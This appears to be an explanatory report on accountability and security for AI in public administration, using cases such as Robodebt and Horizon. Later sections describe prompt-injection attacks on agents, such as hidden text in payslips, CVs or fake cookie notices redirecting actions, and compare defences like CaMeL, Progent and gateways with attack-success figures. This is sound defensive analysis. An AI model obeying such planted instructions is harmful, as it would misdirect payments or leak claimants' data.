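Australia's Robodebt scheme shows that an agency can know exactly how a wrong decision was made and still fail to answer for it. Between 2015 and 2019 the government compared welfare records with annual income figures from the tax office. Where the two did not match and the recipient did not supply other evidence, the scheme spread the year's income evenly across fortnights, the same kind of averaging that caused errors in Michigan's MiDAS. People whose earnings varied appeared to owe money and had to prove they did not. The government unlawfully claimed more than A$1.7 billion from over 400,000 people.

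Australia's Robodebt scheme averaged people's income, a simple calculation that any official could have checked by hand. A royal commission led by the former judge Catherine Holmes reported in July 2023 that the scheme was neither fair nor legal, and that people inside government had reason to know it. Lawyers in the Department of Social Services had advised in 2014 that averaging income this way would need a change in the law, but the proposal went to Cabinet with a statement that it needed no legislation. In 2018 an outside law firm gave the department draft advice that the method was unlawful, and officials left it in draft.

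Holmes found that Scott Morrison, the minister who took the proposal to Cabinet and later became prime minister, had allowed Cabinet to be misled. Morrison rejected the finding. Holmes also criticised senior officials, including Kathryn Campbell, who ran the department that operated the scheme. The Australian Public Service Commission later found that 12 current and former officials had broken the service's code of conduct.

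In a scheme like Robodebt, it makes little sense to blame the official nearest to the recipient, since the fault was in a rule that people far above that official had chosen. Better logs would have added little, because the problem was that people who had received legal warnings failed in their duty to act on them.

### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

In the UK Post Office scandal, the Post Office accused people who did not have the evidence it held about its software. It began installing Horizon, an accounting system made by Fujitsu, in its branches in 1999. When Horizon showed a shortfall at a branch, the Post Office treated it as a debt owed by the subpostmaster, the self-employed person who ran the branch. More than 900 people were convicted of offences such as theft and false accounting in cases that relied on Horizon data. The Post Office itself prosecuted most of them.

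In December 2019 the High Court judge Peter Fraser found that bugs in Horizon could create false shortfalls and had done so many times. Fujitsu staff could also change branch data remotely, which the Post Office had denied. Parliament quashed convictions in bulk in May 2024. In the first volume of his report, published in July 2025, the public inquiry's chair, Wyn Williams, found that some senior and junior Post Office employees knew or should have known that the original version of Horizon could make errors, while the Post Office maintained that Horizon's data was accurate.

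Many subpostmasters could not balance their branch accounts or see why the accounts were wrong, but they had to declare a figure to keep trading. Their signatures were therefore weak grounds for holding them responsible.

English law added to the subpostmasters' difficulties. Under a 1984 statute, prosecutors who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed that requirement in 1999 after the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, criticised it as impractical. Courts then presumed that a computer had worked correctly unless there was evidence otherwise. A subpostmaster had to produce that evidence, but the error logs belonged to the Post Office and Fujitsu. In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for views on changing the presumption.

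The presumption that a working computer gives correct results suits a language model even less than an accounting system, because a model that gets 98% of fields right is working normally when it gets the other 2% wrong. A tribunal that heard the mother's appeal would learn little from proof that the tool had run normally that day, so it would need to see her form.

### What buyers of AI must put in contracts

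An agency can hold a supplier to account only for what it can show the supplier promised. In the United States, the April 2025 memo M-25-22 from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office, sets out what agencies should ask for. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), agencies should write terms into contracts on the use of government data, intellectual property, privacy and *vendor lock-in* (dependence on a supplier that is too costly to leave). They should invite proposals that let them move their data and models elsewhere. They should also get an official's authorisation before using an AI system and monitor the system afterwards.

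Agencies that run their own evaluations should use test data that resembles the real work and that the vendor cannot see. At the benefits office, private test forms that included the new fifth page would have caught the missing children's details before any claimant was harmed.

FedRAMP lets a cloud supplier add a model before telling its customers, so an agency that wants to test a new model before it is added has to require earlier notice in its contract. Without that requirement, the vendor in the benefits case may not have broken any promise by changing the model.

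GAO examined 13 AI purchases at four US departments and agencies, and found that weak contracts had already caused problems. The sample was not designed to represent the whole government, but the cases are specific:

- The Defense Department first funded Maven, its image-analysis programme, without well-defined requirements. Officials learned that they could not hold vendors to their weekly deliverables.
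- The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) bought a tool that helps communities write disaster plans through an existing contract to save time. It then could not require the vendor to test the tool after the award.
- FEMA could not share another tool's damage assessments with federal and state partners, because it had not obtained the necessary data rights.
- A vendor added a chatbot to maintenance software that the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for the whole government, was acquiring. GSA had set no requirement for a chatbot.

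In the chatbot case, GSA had no requirement to judge a failure against. GAO notes that vendor-led purchases can bring new capabilities sooner, but leaving out AI terms raises the risk of unexpected costs and declining performance.

None of the four agencies was systematically recording lessons from its AI purchases. FEMA staff told a vendor that its model struggled to distinguish types of dwelling, but they did not document the problem. FEMA kept the vendor for another 12 months, so colleagues elsewhere could have relied on the tool without knowing its weakness. Missing records affect fault as well as efficiency, because if nobody records a known defect, officials can later believe in good faith that nobody knew about it. All four agencies accepted GAO's recommendation to require such records.

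### European oversight duties and the UK register

The European Union's AI Act gives some legal protection against human sign-off becoming a formality. It classifies AI that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits as high-risk. Providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop them. Public bodies that use the systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. People affected by certain decisions can ask for an explanation of the system's role.

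The benefits office's tool might be exempt from these duties, because the Act exempts some systems that perform only a narrow procedural task. Its introductory text gives the example of turning unstructured data into structured data. A tool that copies a household size from a form into a field does that, yet the copied value decided the mother's claim. Lawmakers originally set the high-risk duties to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until as late as 2 December 2027 for uses of this kind.

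The UK relies more on disclosure. Its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard asks public bodies to publish a record of each significant algorithmic tool, including its purpose, data and human oversight. The government made the standard mandatory for central departments in 2024, but the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee found only 33 published records in January 2025. Departments have added more since then.

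The mother could learn from a record in the register that the office used a tool and which company supplied it, which would help her ask for an explanation. Only the office's own logs could show what the tool proposed in her case.

### Chat tools at Veterans Affairs

Responsibility is hardest to assign when an agency does not know where its staff use AI. The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) gives general-purpose chat tools to clinical staff in the Veterans Health Administration (VHA), which runs its hospitals. The VA's Office of Inspector General (OIG), an independent watchdog inside the department, began a review in October 2025 and in January 2026 warned of a potential risk to patients (*Review of VHA's Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

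According to MeriTalk's *VHA's AI Use Poses Potential Patient Safety Risk, OIG Says* (2026), the inspector general objected that the lack of a process "precludes a feedback loop" and makes it harder to detect patterns in the tools' errors. Without such a process, correcting a chatbot's mistake in one hospital does not warn doctors in another.

VA OIG's final report, *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026), followed in June. TechTarget reported that staff were using the tools for clinical care and documentation, but the department had "no means to measure their breadth of use" for those purposes. The department had also not classed the tools as high-impact, according to Nextgov/FCW's *VA’s AI chatbots not designated high-impact, despite clinical use, watchdog says* (2026).

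That label brings extra safeguards. OMB applies it to AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect, among other things, people's safety or civil rights. A general chatbot is hard to classify because the same tool may tidy an email and summarise a patient's history. FedScoop linked the gaps to the department's efforts to follow the administration's push to remove barriers to AI.

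The inspector general recommended reviewing oversight of the tools, evaluating them as high-impact and requiring safeguards, and bringing AI risks into existing patient safety programmes. The department accepted the first recommendation in principle and the other two in full. Using the existing safety programmes is sensible because clinicians already report errors there, and a separate system for reporting AI errors would depend on clinicians first recognising that AI was involved.

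### A disputed Army contract

Trax International, which lost a bid for a US Army contract, has alleged that AI caused an error in the evaluation and that the Army will not reveal whether it used AI. The contract was for support services at White Sands Missile Range, a test site in New Mexico. The Army chose Southwest Range Services because it judged that company's technical proposal to be better, although its price of about $449.4 million was $29.4 million higher than Trax's.

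GAO, which also rules on complaints from losing bidders, denied Trax's protest on 14 May 2026. *TRAX International Corporation* (2026) does not discuss AI, but it notes that the Army conceded one mistake. Evaluators had marked Trax down for proposing to "mirror" the range's organisational structure as a way to reassign existing staff. Trax said its proposal mentioned mirroring only once, in a different section.

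GAO held that the error did no competitive harm. The official who chose the winner had listed the weakness but did not mention it when explaining why Southwest Range's proposal was superior. That explanation relied on Southwest Range's strengths, which outnumbered Trax's.

Trax sued in the US Court of Federal Claims in late July. It calls the mistake a "classic AI hallucination" that nobody on the evaluation board checked, according to Washington Technology's *Contractor alleges Army inappropriately used AI to make $450M contract award* (2026). The Army said that the official who made the award did not use AI, but Trax says the Army refused to say whether the board had, according to Federal News Network's *Lawsuit over Army’s use of AI in contract award could increase transparency*. The board's use of AI would matter because, in Trax's account, the official simply adopted the board's findings.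 If AI produced the strengths credited to Southwest Range as well as the weakness, GAO's reason for calling the error harmless would be much weaker.

The allegation remains unproven. A hurried human evaluator could have made the same mistake by carrying a phrase from one section of a proposal to another. The Army declined to comment on the case, which was still at an early stage when Washington Technology reported it in August. In an earlier dispute, the contractor Salient CRGT alleged that a Defense Department agency had used AI instead of people to evaluate bids. GAO treated that claim as abandoned and dismissed it in January 2026 without deciding whether it was true.

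No federal acquisition rule specifically covers the use of AI in evaluating bids, so a bidder has to argue under the general rules that the decision was arbitrary. Ira Rushing, a lawyer at the firm Tully Rinckey, told Federal News Network that an award will look arbitrary if the agency cannot document that a person meaningfully reviewed the AI's output. David Timm of the law firm Burr & Forman wrote in a Washington Technology op-ed that few civilian agencies report their use of AI in evaluating bids as high-impact, and that agencies' failure to follow OMB's rules will make it harder for bidders to prove their allegations. If Trax's case survives a motion to dismiss, the company could ask for the board's records through the court's evidence-gathering process.

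## Containing the risk or replacing the old systems first

Logs and contracts help an agency explain and correct a wrong decision. The agency can make wrong decisions rarer or less harmful by limiting what its AI tools can do, or by replacing the old systems that let errors and attacks spread. Replacement takes years, so an agency that wants AI sooner has to rely on limiting the tools.

### Deterministic safeguards

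A *deterministic safeguard* is a limit that ordinary code enforces whatever the model outputs. For example, the benefits office could put a small program between its document tool and the case system. The program would accept values for 12 named fields on the claim the tool is processing and discard everything else, including bank details. If hidden text in a payslip made the model output a new account number, the program would discard it without having to recognise the attack. It would also discard an account number that the model output by mistake.

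A filter has to recognise a malicious instruction in order to block it. David C of the NCSC advises developers to concentrate more on deterministic safeguards than on keeping malicious text away from the model. He is especially wary of filters that block known phrases, because attackers can reword an instruction endlessly. The office can list the few things its tool needs to do, but not every sentence a claimant might write.

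He also points out that attackers will probably have to refine their attacks, so failed tool calls can reveal an attempt early. The document tool isn't meant to propose bank accounts, so staff should investigate even one discarded account number.

A deterministic safeguard enforces a rule whether or not the rule is right. Michigan's MiDAS applied its rules the same way every time, but most of the fraud findings it made without human involvement were wrong. The office's program would also accept a monthly income of £300 for someone who earns £1,300.

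### Giving the model only the stranger's rights

David C recommends a simple rule that came out of an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes information from someone, its privileges drop to that person's. For a claimant's payslip, the rule could work as follows:

1. Before the model reads any documents, a program uses the office's own rights to find the claim.
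2. The program checks who supplied the next document, in this case the claimant.
3. It removes every right the claimant lacks. She may submit figures for her own claim and see her own file, but she may not approve a claim, open someone else's or write to the mainframe.
4. The model reads the payslip and proposes values. The office treats them like figures the claimant typed herself, which a caseworker still has to check.
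5. The rights stay reduced until the program clears the prompt and starts the next claim, because the payslip's text can influence every answer until then.

If a program put 50 claimants' documents into one prompt, the model would have almost no rights left, since no claimant may see another's file. The rule therefore favours processing one application at a time.

The rule also prevents some useful work. Suppose an assistant reads an email from someone asking why a payment is late. Anyone could have sent it, so the assistant has only the rights of an anonymous member of the public and may not open the claimant's file. It could open the file if the claimant logged in and asked the same question.

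*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to a security model that K. J. Biba published in 1977, in which a program that reads untrusted data may no longer change trusted data. The benefits office's mainframe cannot enforce this rule, so another program has to enforce it before a request reaches the mainframe.

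### How CaMeL separates planning from reading

CaMeL ("capabilities for machine learning") is an agent design that Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025. It uses two models, as Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) explain in *CaMeLoT*. For example, a caseworker might ask an agent to read a new payslip, save the income as a draft value and send the claimant a confirmation.

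1. The *privileged* model sees only the caseworker's request. It writes a short program that lists the steps.
2. An *interpreter*, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line.
3. When a step needs information from the payslip, the interpreter gives the payslip to a *quarantined* model. This model has no tools and can only return a value, such as an income.
4. The interpreter stores the value with labels that record where it came from and who may read it. The privileged model does not see the value.
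5. Before each tool call, a rule written in ordinary code checks the labels and allows or refuses the call. One rule might refuse to send a letter to an address that came from an uploaded document.

A hidden instruction to send the whole file to an outsider reaches only the quarantined model, which cannot send anything or add a step to the program. A hidden instruction could still make that model return £300 instead of £1,300.

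CaMeL did well on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 tasks such as paying bills and handling messages. Narisetty and colleagues report that it completed 77% of the tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and that no attack of the kind it covers succeeded. CaMeL used about 2.8 times as much input text and 2.7 times as much output text as the undefended agent, which raises the running cost. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) gives an earlier completion figure of 67%. If the seven-percentage-point gap applied to the benefits office, staff would have to finish another 56 applications a day.

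### Harder tests in 2026

AgentDojo suits CaMeL because an agent can plan nearly all of the benchmark's tasks in advance. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) report in *AgentDyn* that only six of the 97 require a change of plan. They built 60 tasks that all require such a change, and in which the agent also has to follow some helpful outside instructions, such as a web page's request to log in first. They then ran 560 attack cases. The table shows results for agents running on GPT-4o, except for MetaSecAlign, which is itself a model.

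| Defence | Tasks completed without an attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 37.8% |
| Spotlighting (marking untrusted text) | 55.0% | 27.6% |
| MetaSecAlign (training) | 55.0% | 9.0% |
| DRIFT (a plan that a checker can amend) | 30.0% | 0.8% |
| Progent (rules for each tool call) | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 0% |

CaMeL stopped every attack but completed no tasks, and the result was the same on the three other models in the main comparison. MetaSecAlign offered the best balance of security and task completion, but Li and colleagues used one well-known attack wording, and MetaSecAlign has done badly against adaptive attacks. CaMeL's failure to complete tasks matters less for processing benefits forms, where the steps are the same each time, than for an assistant that has to read a letter before deciding how to handle it.

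Some old systems have no modern interface, so an agent can use them only through the screen. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted CaMeL to such agents. The privileged model cannot see the screen, so it has to plan for every situation that might arise. Its plans averaged 41 tool calls, compared with about five on AgentDojo. The adapted agent kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models on a test of ordinary computer tasks.

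Foerster and colleagues left out CaMeL's rules on labelled values because the same click could log in or delete a record, depending on what is on the screen. They also showed that a fake cookie notice in an advertisement could make the agent take a harmful branch of its own plan. A mainframe has a limited set of screens that rarely change and carry no advertisements, so planning for it may be easier. But the model that reads the screen would still see whatever a claimant typed in a comments field.

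Progent, a security tool that an agency can add to an existing AI agent, had mixed results in testing. Narisetty and colleagues ran it with a small open model and found that attack success fell from 25.8% to 4.2%. An attack they designed to get around Progent succeeded only 2.6% of the time, though they acknowledge that the attack may have been weak. However, the share of tasks completed under attack fell from 45% to 27%, and each task took about 15 times as many model calls. The researchers work for a start-up that builds its own security tools on this approach.

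*INFUSE* tested Progent and a CaMeL-style control on five models in October 2026. Nine of the ten comparisons showed no clear fall in attack success. The researchers limit this finding to their own versions, which they adapted for command-line agents. Such controls may work poorly on a command line, because a few general commands can do almost anything. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, give the example of an agent that can only search for files and move them. Hidden text could still make it find sensitive files and move them to a public drive.

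CaMeL's rules check one action at a time. Nikolaou and colleagues extended CaMeL to check the whole plan before anything runs, so an agency could, for example, require a caseworker's approval before any payment change. An unsafe plan goes back to the model for repair. The check simplifies loops, so it may reject some safe plans.

These designs also depend on how people use and maintain them. If a caseworker pastes part of a claimant's letter into a request, CaMeL treats the pasted text as trusted. Each tool needs its own rules, and Tallam and Miller warn that an organisation with hundreds of interfaces will end up with duplicated and inconsistent rules. Frequent approval requests can also lead staff to approve them without reading.

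### Design patterns for narrower tools

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think it unlikely that general-purpose agents built on current models can offer reliable safety guarantees. They recommend building agents for specific jobs and ensuring that any untrusted text an agent reads cannot trigger a consequential action. They describe six patterns, which the benefits office could use as follows.

| Pattern | How it works | Possible use | What malicious text could still do |
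|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and does not see the results | Directing website visitors to the right form | Make it pick the wrong item |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its steps before it reads any outside data | Emailing a manager the day's appointments | Change the email's content, but not its recipient |
| Map-reduce | A separate copy of the model reads each document and returns a restricted answer | Sorting applications by type | Get its own document misfiled |
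| Dual LLM | One model uses tools, and another without tools reads untrusted text | Drafting replies to letters | Put false statements in a draft |
| Code then execute | The model writes a program, as in CaMeL | Updating a claim from a payslip | Change a value the program uses |
| Context minimisation | Software removes the user's question before the model writes its answer | Answering questions about benefit rules | Affect which rules the model looks up |

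Their case study closest to a benefits office is a tool that screens job applicants. A separate copy of the model reads each CV and extracts fixed details, such as years of experience, and another step ranks the candidates. An applicant who hides instructions in a CV can improve their own ranking, just as they could by lying in it, but cannot make the tool reject someone else.

The benefits office's tool could work the same way, because most of its 12 fields hold numbers, dates or choices from a list, which can't contain an instruction. Its free-text summary could contain one, so the office could replace it with a fixed sentence that ordinary code fills in, such as "household of three, monthly income £1,900, one document missing". Unless they opened the file, caseworkers would then miss details that fit no field, such as a letter explaining that the claimant has just left a violent partner.

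### Measures for the old systems themselves

A *gateway* is a program that sits in front of an old system and handles requests to it. The mainframe's account can read all claims, but the gateway can release only the claim a caseworker has open. It can also cap the number of requests. The office processes 800 applications a day, so if the cap were 1,000 a day, a hijacked tool that got past the other checks would need 200 days to copy a year's 200,000 applications. The office has to build the gateway, update it whenever the mainframe changes, and protect it carefully, because it holds the mainframe's broad rights and could become a confused deputy. Any older connection that bypasses the gateway also stays open.

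A supporter of *low-code* tools, which let staff build software with little programming, is quoted in Computer Weekly as calling new front ends on old systems "putting lipstick on a pig" because the process behind them stays out of date. The criticism is fair if the project ends with the gateway. But once other systems connect to the gateway instead of the mainframe, the office can replace the mainframe in stages without changing all of those systems.

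With a *read-only copy*, an AI assistant can search records but cannot change the originals. Each night the office could copy the records that staff need into a separate database, leaving out bank details. The copy takes up storage and creates a second set of personal data to protect. It can be a day out of date, so an assistant might miss a job that a claimant reported that morning. A hijacked assistant could still leak whatever the copy contains.

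Output checks compare a proposed value with an *authoritative record*, which the law or the agency treats as true. Suppose the office compares each income with tax data, the tool gets 2% of incomes wrong, and the tax data is out of date for 10% of claimants. If every wrong income differs from the tax data, the check flags 4,000 errors and 19,600 correct values a year. Reviewing all the flags at five minutes each would take one caseworker slightly more than a year. Only about one in six flags is a real error, so staff may start to dismiss them. The check cannot help with fields that have no outside record, and it does harm if staff treat the record as proof, as HMRC did with travel data.

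In a staged release, the office gives the tool a few cases first and more as results come in. If 10% of applications go through the tool for four weeks, it handles 1,600 cases. A fault that affects one application in 1,000 has an 80% chance of appearing at least once in that time, but a fault that affects one in 10,000 has only a 15% chance. Staff also have to run two procedures side by side, and an attacker can wait for the full launch.

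*Rollback* means returning to an earlier version that worked. For this to be possible, the office has to keep the old prompt and settings, and the supplier has to keep offering the old model. Rollback does not remove errors already in the data. Restoring the mainframe from last week's backup would remove them, but it would also erase a week of genuine changes, so the office needs a separate list of the values the tool entered to correct each error.

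A manual fallback works only if enough staff still know how to process a claim without the tool. Suppose typing a claim takes 15 minutes and checking the tool's version takes ten. The 19 caseworkers who can check 800 claims a day could type only 532, so a two-week failure would leave about 2,700 claims waiting. If the office had cut its staff to four, they could type 112 a day. If each of the 19 practiced by working by hand one day a month, the office would process only about 270 fewer claims that month, a third of one day's applications. Practice maintains skills, but it does not restore jobs that the office has cut, and it does not help while nobody notices that the tool has gone wrong.

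Together with the controls from earlier examples, these measures would leave the benefits office with the following exposure.

| Risk | Control | Remaining exposure |
|---|---|---|
| The model misreads a payslip | Comparison with tax data | Fields with no outside record, such as household size |
| Hidden text redirects a payment | The tool cannot write bank details | Someone who takes over the claimant's online account |
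| An attachment gives a false income | Comparison with tax data | Cash earnings and very recent changes in pay |
| A hijacked tool reads other claims | A gateway that releases one claim at a time | Flaws in the gateway and connections that bypass it |
| The supplier changes the model | A pinned version, paired tests and staged release | Rare errors, and changes outside the model |
| A thief steals the supplier's access token | Tokens that expire quickly | Data the supplier has already stored |
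| The tool fails | Manual processing that staff practise | A backlog, if too few staff remain |
| Staff cannot trace a wrong value | Saved outputs and a list of the tool's values | Decisions that other agencies made from copies |

### What the Five Eyes agencies advise

In joint guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate and its Five Eyes partners recommend using AI agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never giving them broad access to sensitive data or critical systems. The agencies also suggest considering simpler solutions for repetitive work, including dropping processes of little value. At the benefits office, asking claimants for fewer documents might reduce the need for AI.

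Paying benefits is sensitive and not low-risk, so the advice rules out an agent that changes payment records by itself. The advice is less clear about the document tool, which only proposes values and so is not an agent. The agencies set no threshold for "low-risk", but they tell organisations to classify an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. They also say that system designers or operators, never the agent itself, should decide which actions need human approval.

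An appendix lists what an organisation should have in place before it introduces agents. The main prerequisites are:

- strong authentication, least privilege and short-lived credentials
- an isolated environment with encryption and limits on the number of requests
- components that the system's owner fully understands and whose risks the owner accepts
- controls on outside suppliers, an analysis of likely threats, and an incident plan that staff regularly test

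An office with a shared service account, an old password and undocumented interfaces fails several of these requirements before it buys any AI, so agencies with old systems have the most preparation to do.

In December 2025 several of the same agencies published joint principles for adding AI to *operational technology*, the computers that control equipment such as pumps and power lines. They advise organisations to understand the risks of AI, check that it suits the particular use, set up governance and testing, keep human oversight, and make sure the system can fail safely. A benefits mainframe, though not operational technology, may also run for decades and be hard to stop for repairs.

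The Five Eyes agencies tell organisations to make agents stop and ask a person when they are unsure. But if a benefits system stops paying while it waits for an answer, claimants may be unable to buy food. A safer default would be to keep paying the last approved amount and send the case to a caseworker.

### The case for replacing old systems first

Limits around an AI tool leave the old system's faults in place, and a government body that doesn't understand its systems well cannot meet many of the agencies' prerequisites. Old systems also cost about 40% more to maintain than modern ones, UK minister Ian Murray told Parliament in June 2026, according to Parallel Parliament.

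His department had already moved in this direction. In a letter dated 1 April (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Correspondence from Minister for Digital Government and Data*, 2026), Murray set out changes to speed up the replacement of outdated systems, which the department called "our most urgent task". He argued that when old government systems fail, people without a safety net suffer most. The department closed four AI pilots, according to Global Government Forum's *UK closes AI pilots amid ‘strategic changes’ to prioritise legacy tech overhaul* (2026). These were Parlex, which searched parliamentary debates; Redbox, which summarised policy documents; Caddy, which helped Citizens Advice staff; and Medguard, which supported pharmacists.

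The decision is weaker evidence for replacing old systems first than it seems. Murray also said that widely available products had overtaken several of the pilots, so some might have closed anyway. The department moved staff to other priorities but did not stop adding AI. Work continues on Extract, which digitises old planning documents, and Consult, which analyses responses to public consultations.

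Replacement is also slow and can fail. The Department for Work and Pensions has spent seven years moving to the public cloud and had moved 70% of its services by October 2025, according to Computer Weekly. The Home Office began a programme to transform the Police National Database in 2021. Beyond the Vote's *Letter to the Acting Permanent Secretary relating to the Police National Database* (2026) describes the programme's apparent failure and the decision to bring the work in-house. MiDAS also replaced an old mainframe.

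An agency also has to decide which systems to replace first, and the UK government does not yet have good figures to guide it. In December 2025 the technology department had just given itself a few more months to work out how to measure the cost of old systems and to ensure that repair money reaches them, according to PublicTechnology's *GDS and Treasury monitor departments to prevent diversion of funding* (2025). In May 2026 it moved the target for both from January to autumn, according to Beyond the Vote, and said the work on measuring costs was late because it had taken time to put enough resources in place.

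The Public Accounts Committee had asked for a list of priority systems within six months. Its chair, Geoffrey Clifton-Brown, wrote in April that the department probably already had enough information, according to Beyond the Vote (2026). Emran Mian replied that the 2024 data had gaps and that a system's severity score did not reliably show where staff wasted the most effort, Beyond the Vote reports. The second point is a good reason not to use the scores to find savings, but a weaker reason to delay a list based on security, which the scores measure to some extent and which was one of the committee's main concerns.

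### The case for adding AI now behind strict limits

Claimants cannot wait seven years for a faster decision. A tool that reads one application and proposes 12 values can do only limited harm, and the office can switch it off. The office would need to do much of the preparation, such as splitting up shared accounts and finding unlisted interfaces, before replacing the mainframe anyway, so that work is useful even if the office drops the tool.

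Strict limits remove much of the benefit of adding AI. CaMeL completed none of the open-ended tasks, and a caseworker who opens every payslip to check the tool saves less time. Managers will therefore feel pressure to loosen the limits once the tool seems to work. The Five Eyes agencies do recommend giving agents more access in stages, but with continuous evaluation and a readiness to withdraw that access. The office will also have to deal with the new connection when it eventually replaces the mainframe.

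### The case for using AI to speed up replacement

AI can also help programmers repair old software. The technology department tested such tools with the environment department, Defra, and found that they did nine months of work in four weeks. Defra's teams then continued without further help, and the technology department extended the pilots to four more organisations, according to Beyond the Vote.

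This use avoids many of the dangers of putting a model into daily operations. The model helps write code, engineers test it, and the finished program gives the same answer to the same input every time. At the benefits office, engineers could run the old and new programs on the same past claims and investigate every difference. But matching outputs would show only that the new program copies the old one, including any mistakes nobody has noticed. The old program may also contain rules for rare cases that none of the test claims cover.

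The Defra figure comes from the department that ran the pilot, and the published summary includes no measure of the code's quality. Faster coding also speeds up only part of the replacement. If coding accounts for 30% of a five-year programme and AI makes it ten times as fast, the programme still takes about three years and eight months. Moving the data, testing the connections and retraining staff take up most of the rest.

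### Attackers and the cost of waiting

AI also helps attackers, which may make delay riskier. As AI models make security holes easier to find and exploit, the owner of a modern system can patch faster, but the owner of an old one often cannot. An unchanged system therefore becomes more dangerous each year. Clifton-Brown gave security as a reason not to delay the list of priority systems, and added that old systems reduce the government's capacity to support AI.

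This argument strengthens the case for replacing old systems and for using AI to do it faster, but it also counts against connecting new tools to a vulnerable system in the meantime, since each connection is another possible way in. An agency that cannot replace a system soon can reduce the risk by cutting it off from the rest of the network and sending all requests through a gateway. At the benefits office, that would mean closing the old direct connections, including the weekly address extract whose recipients nobody has listed.
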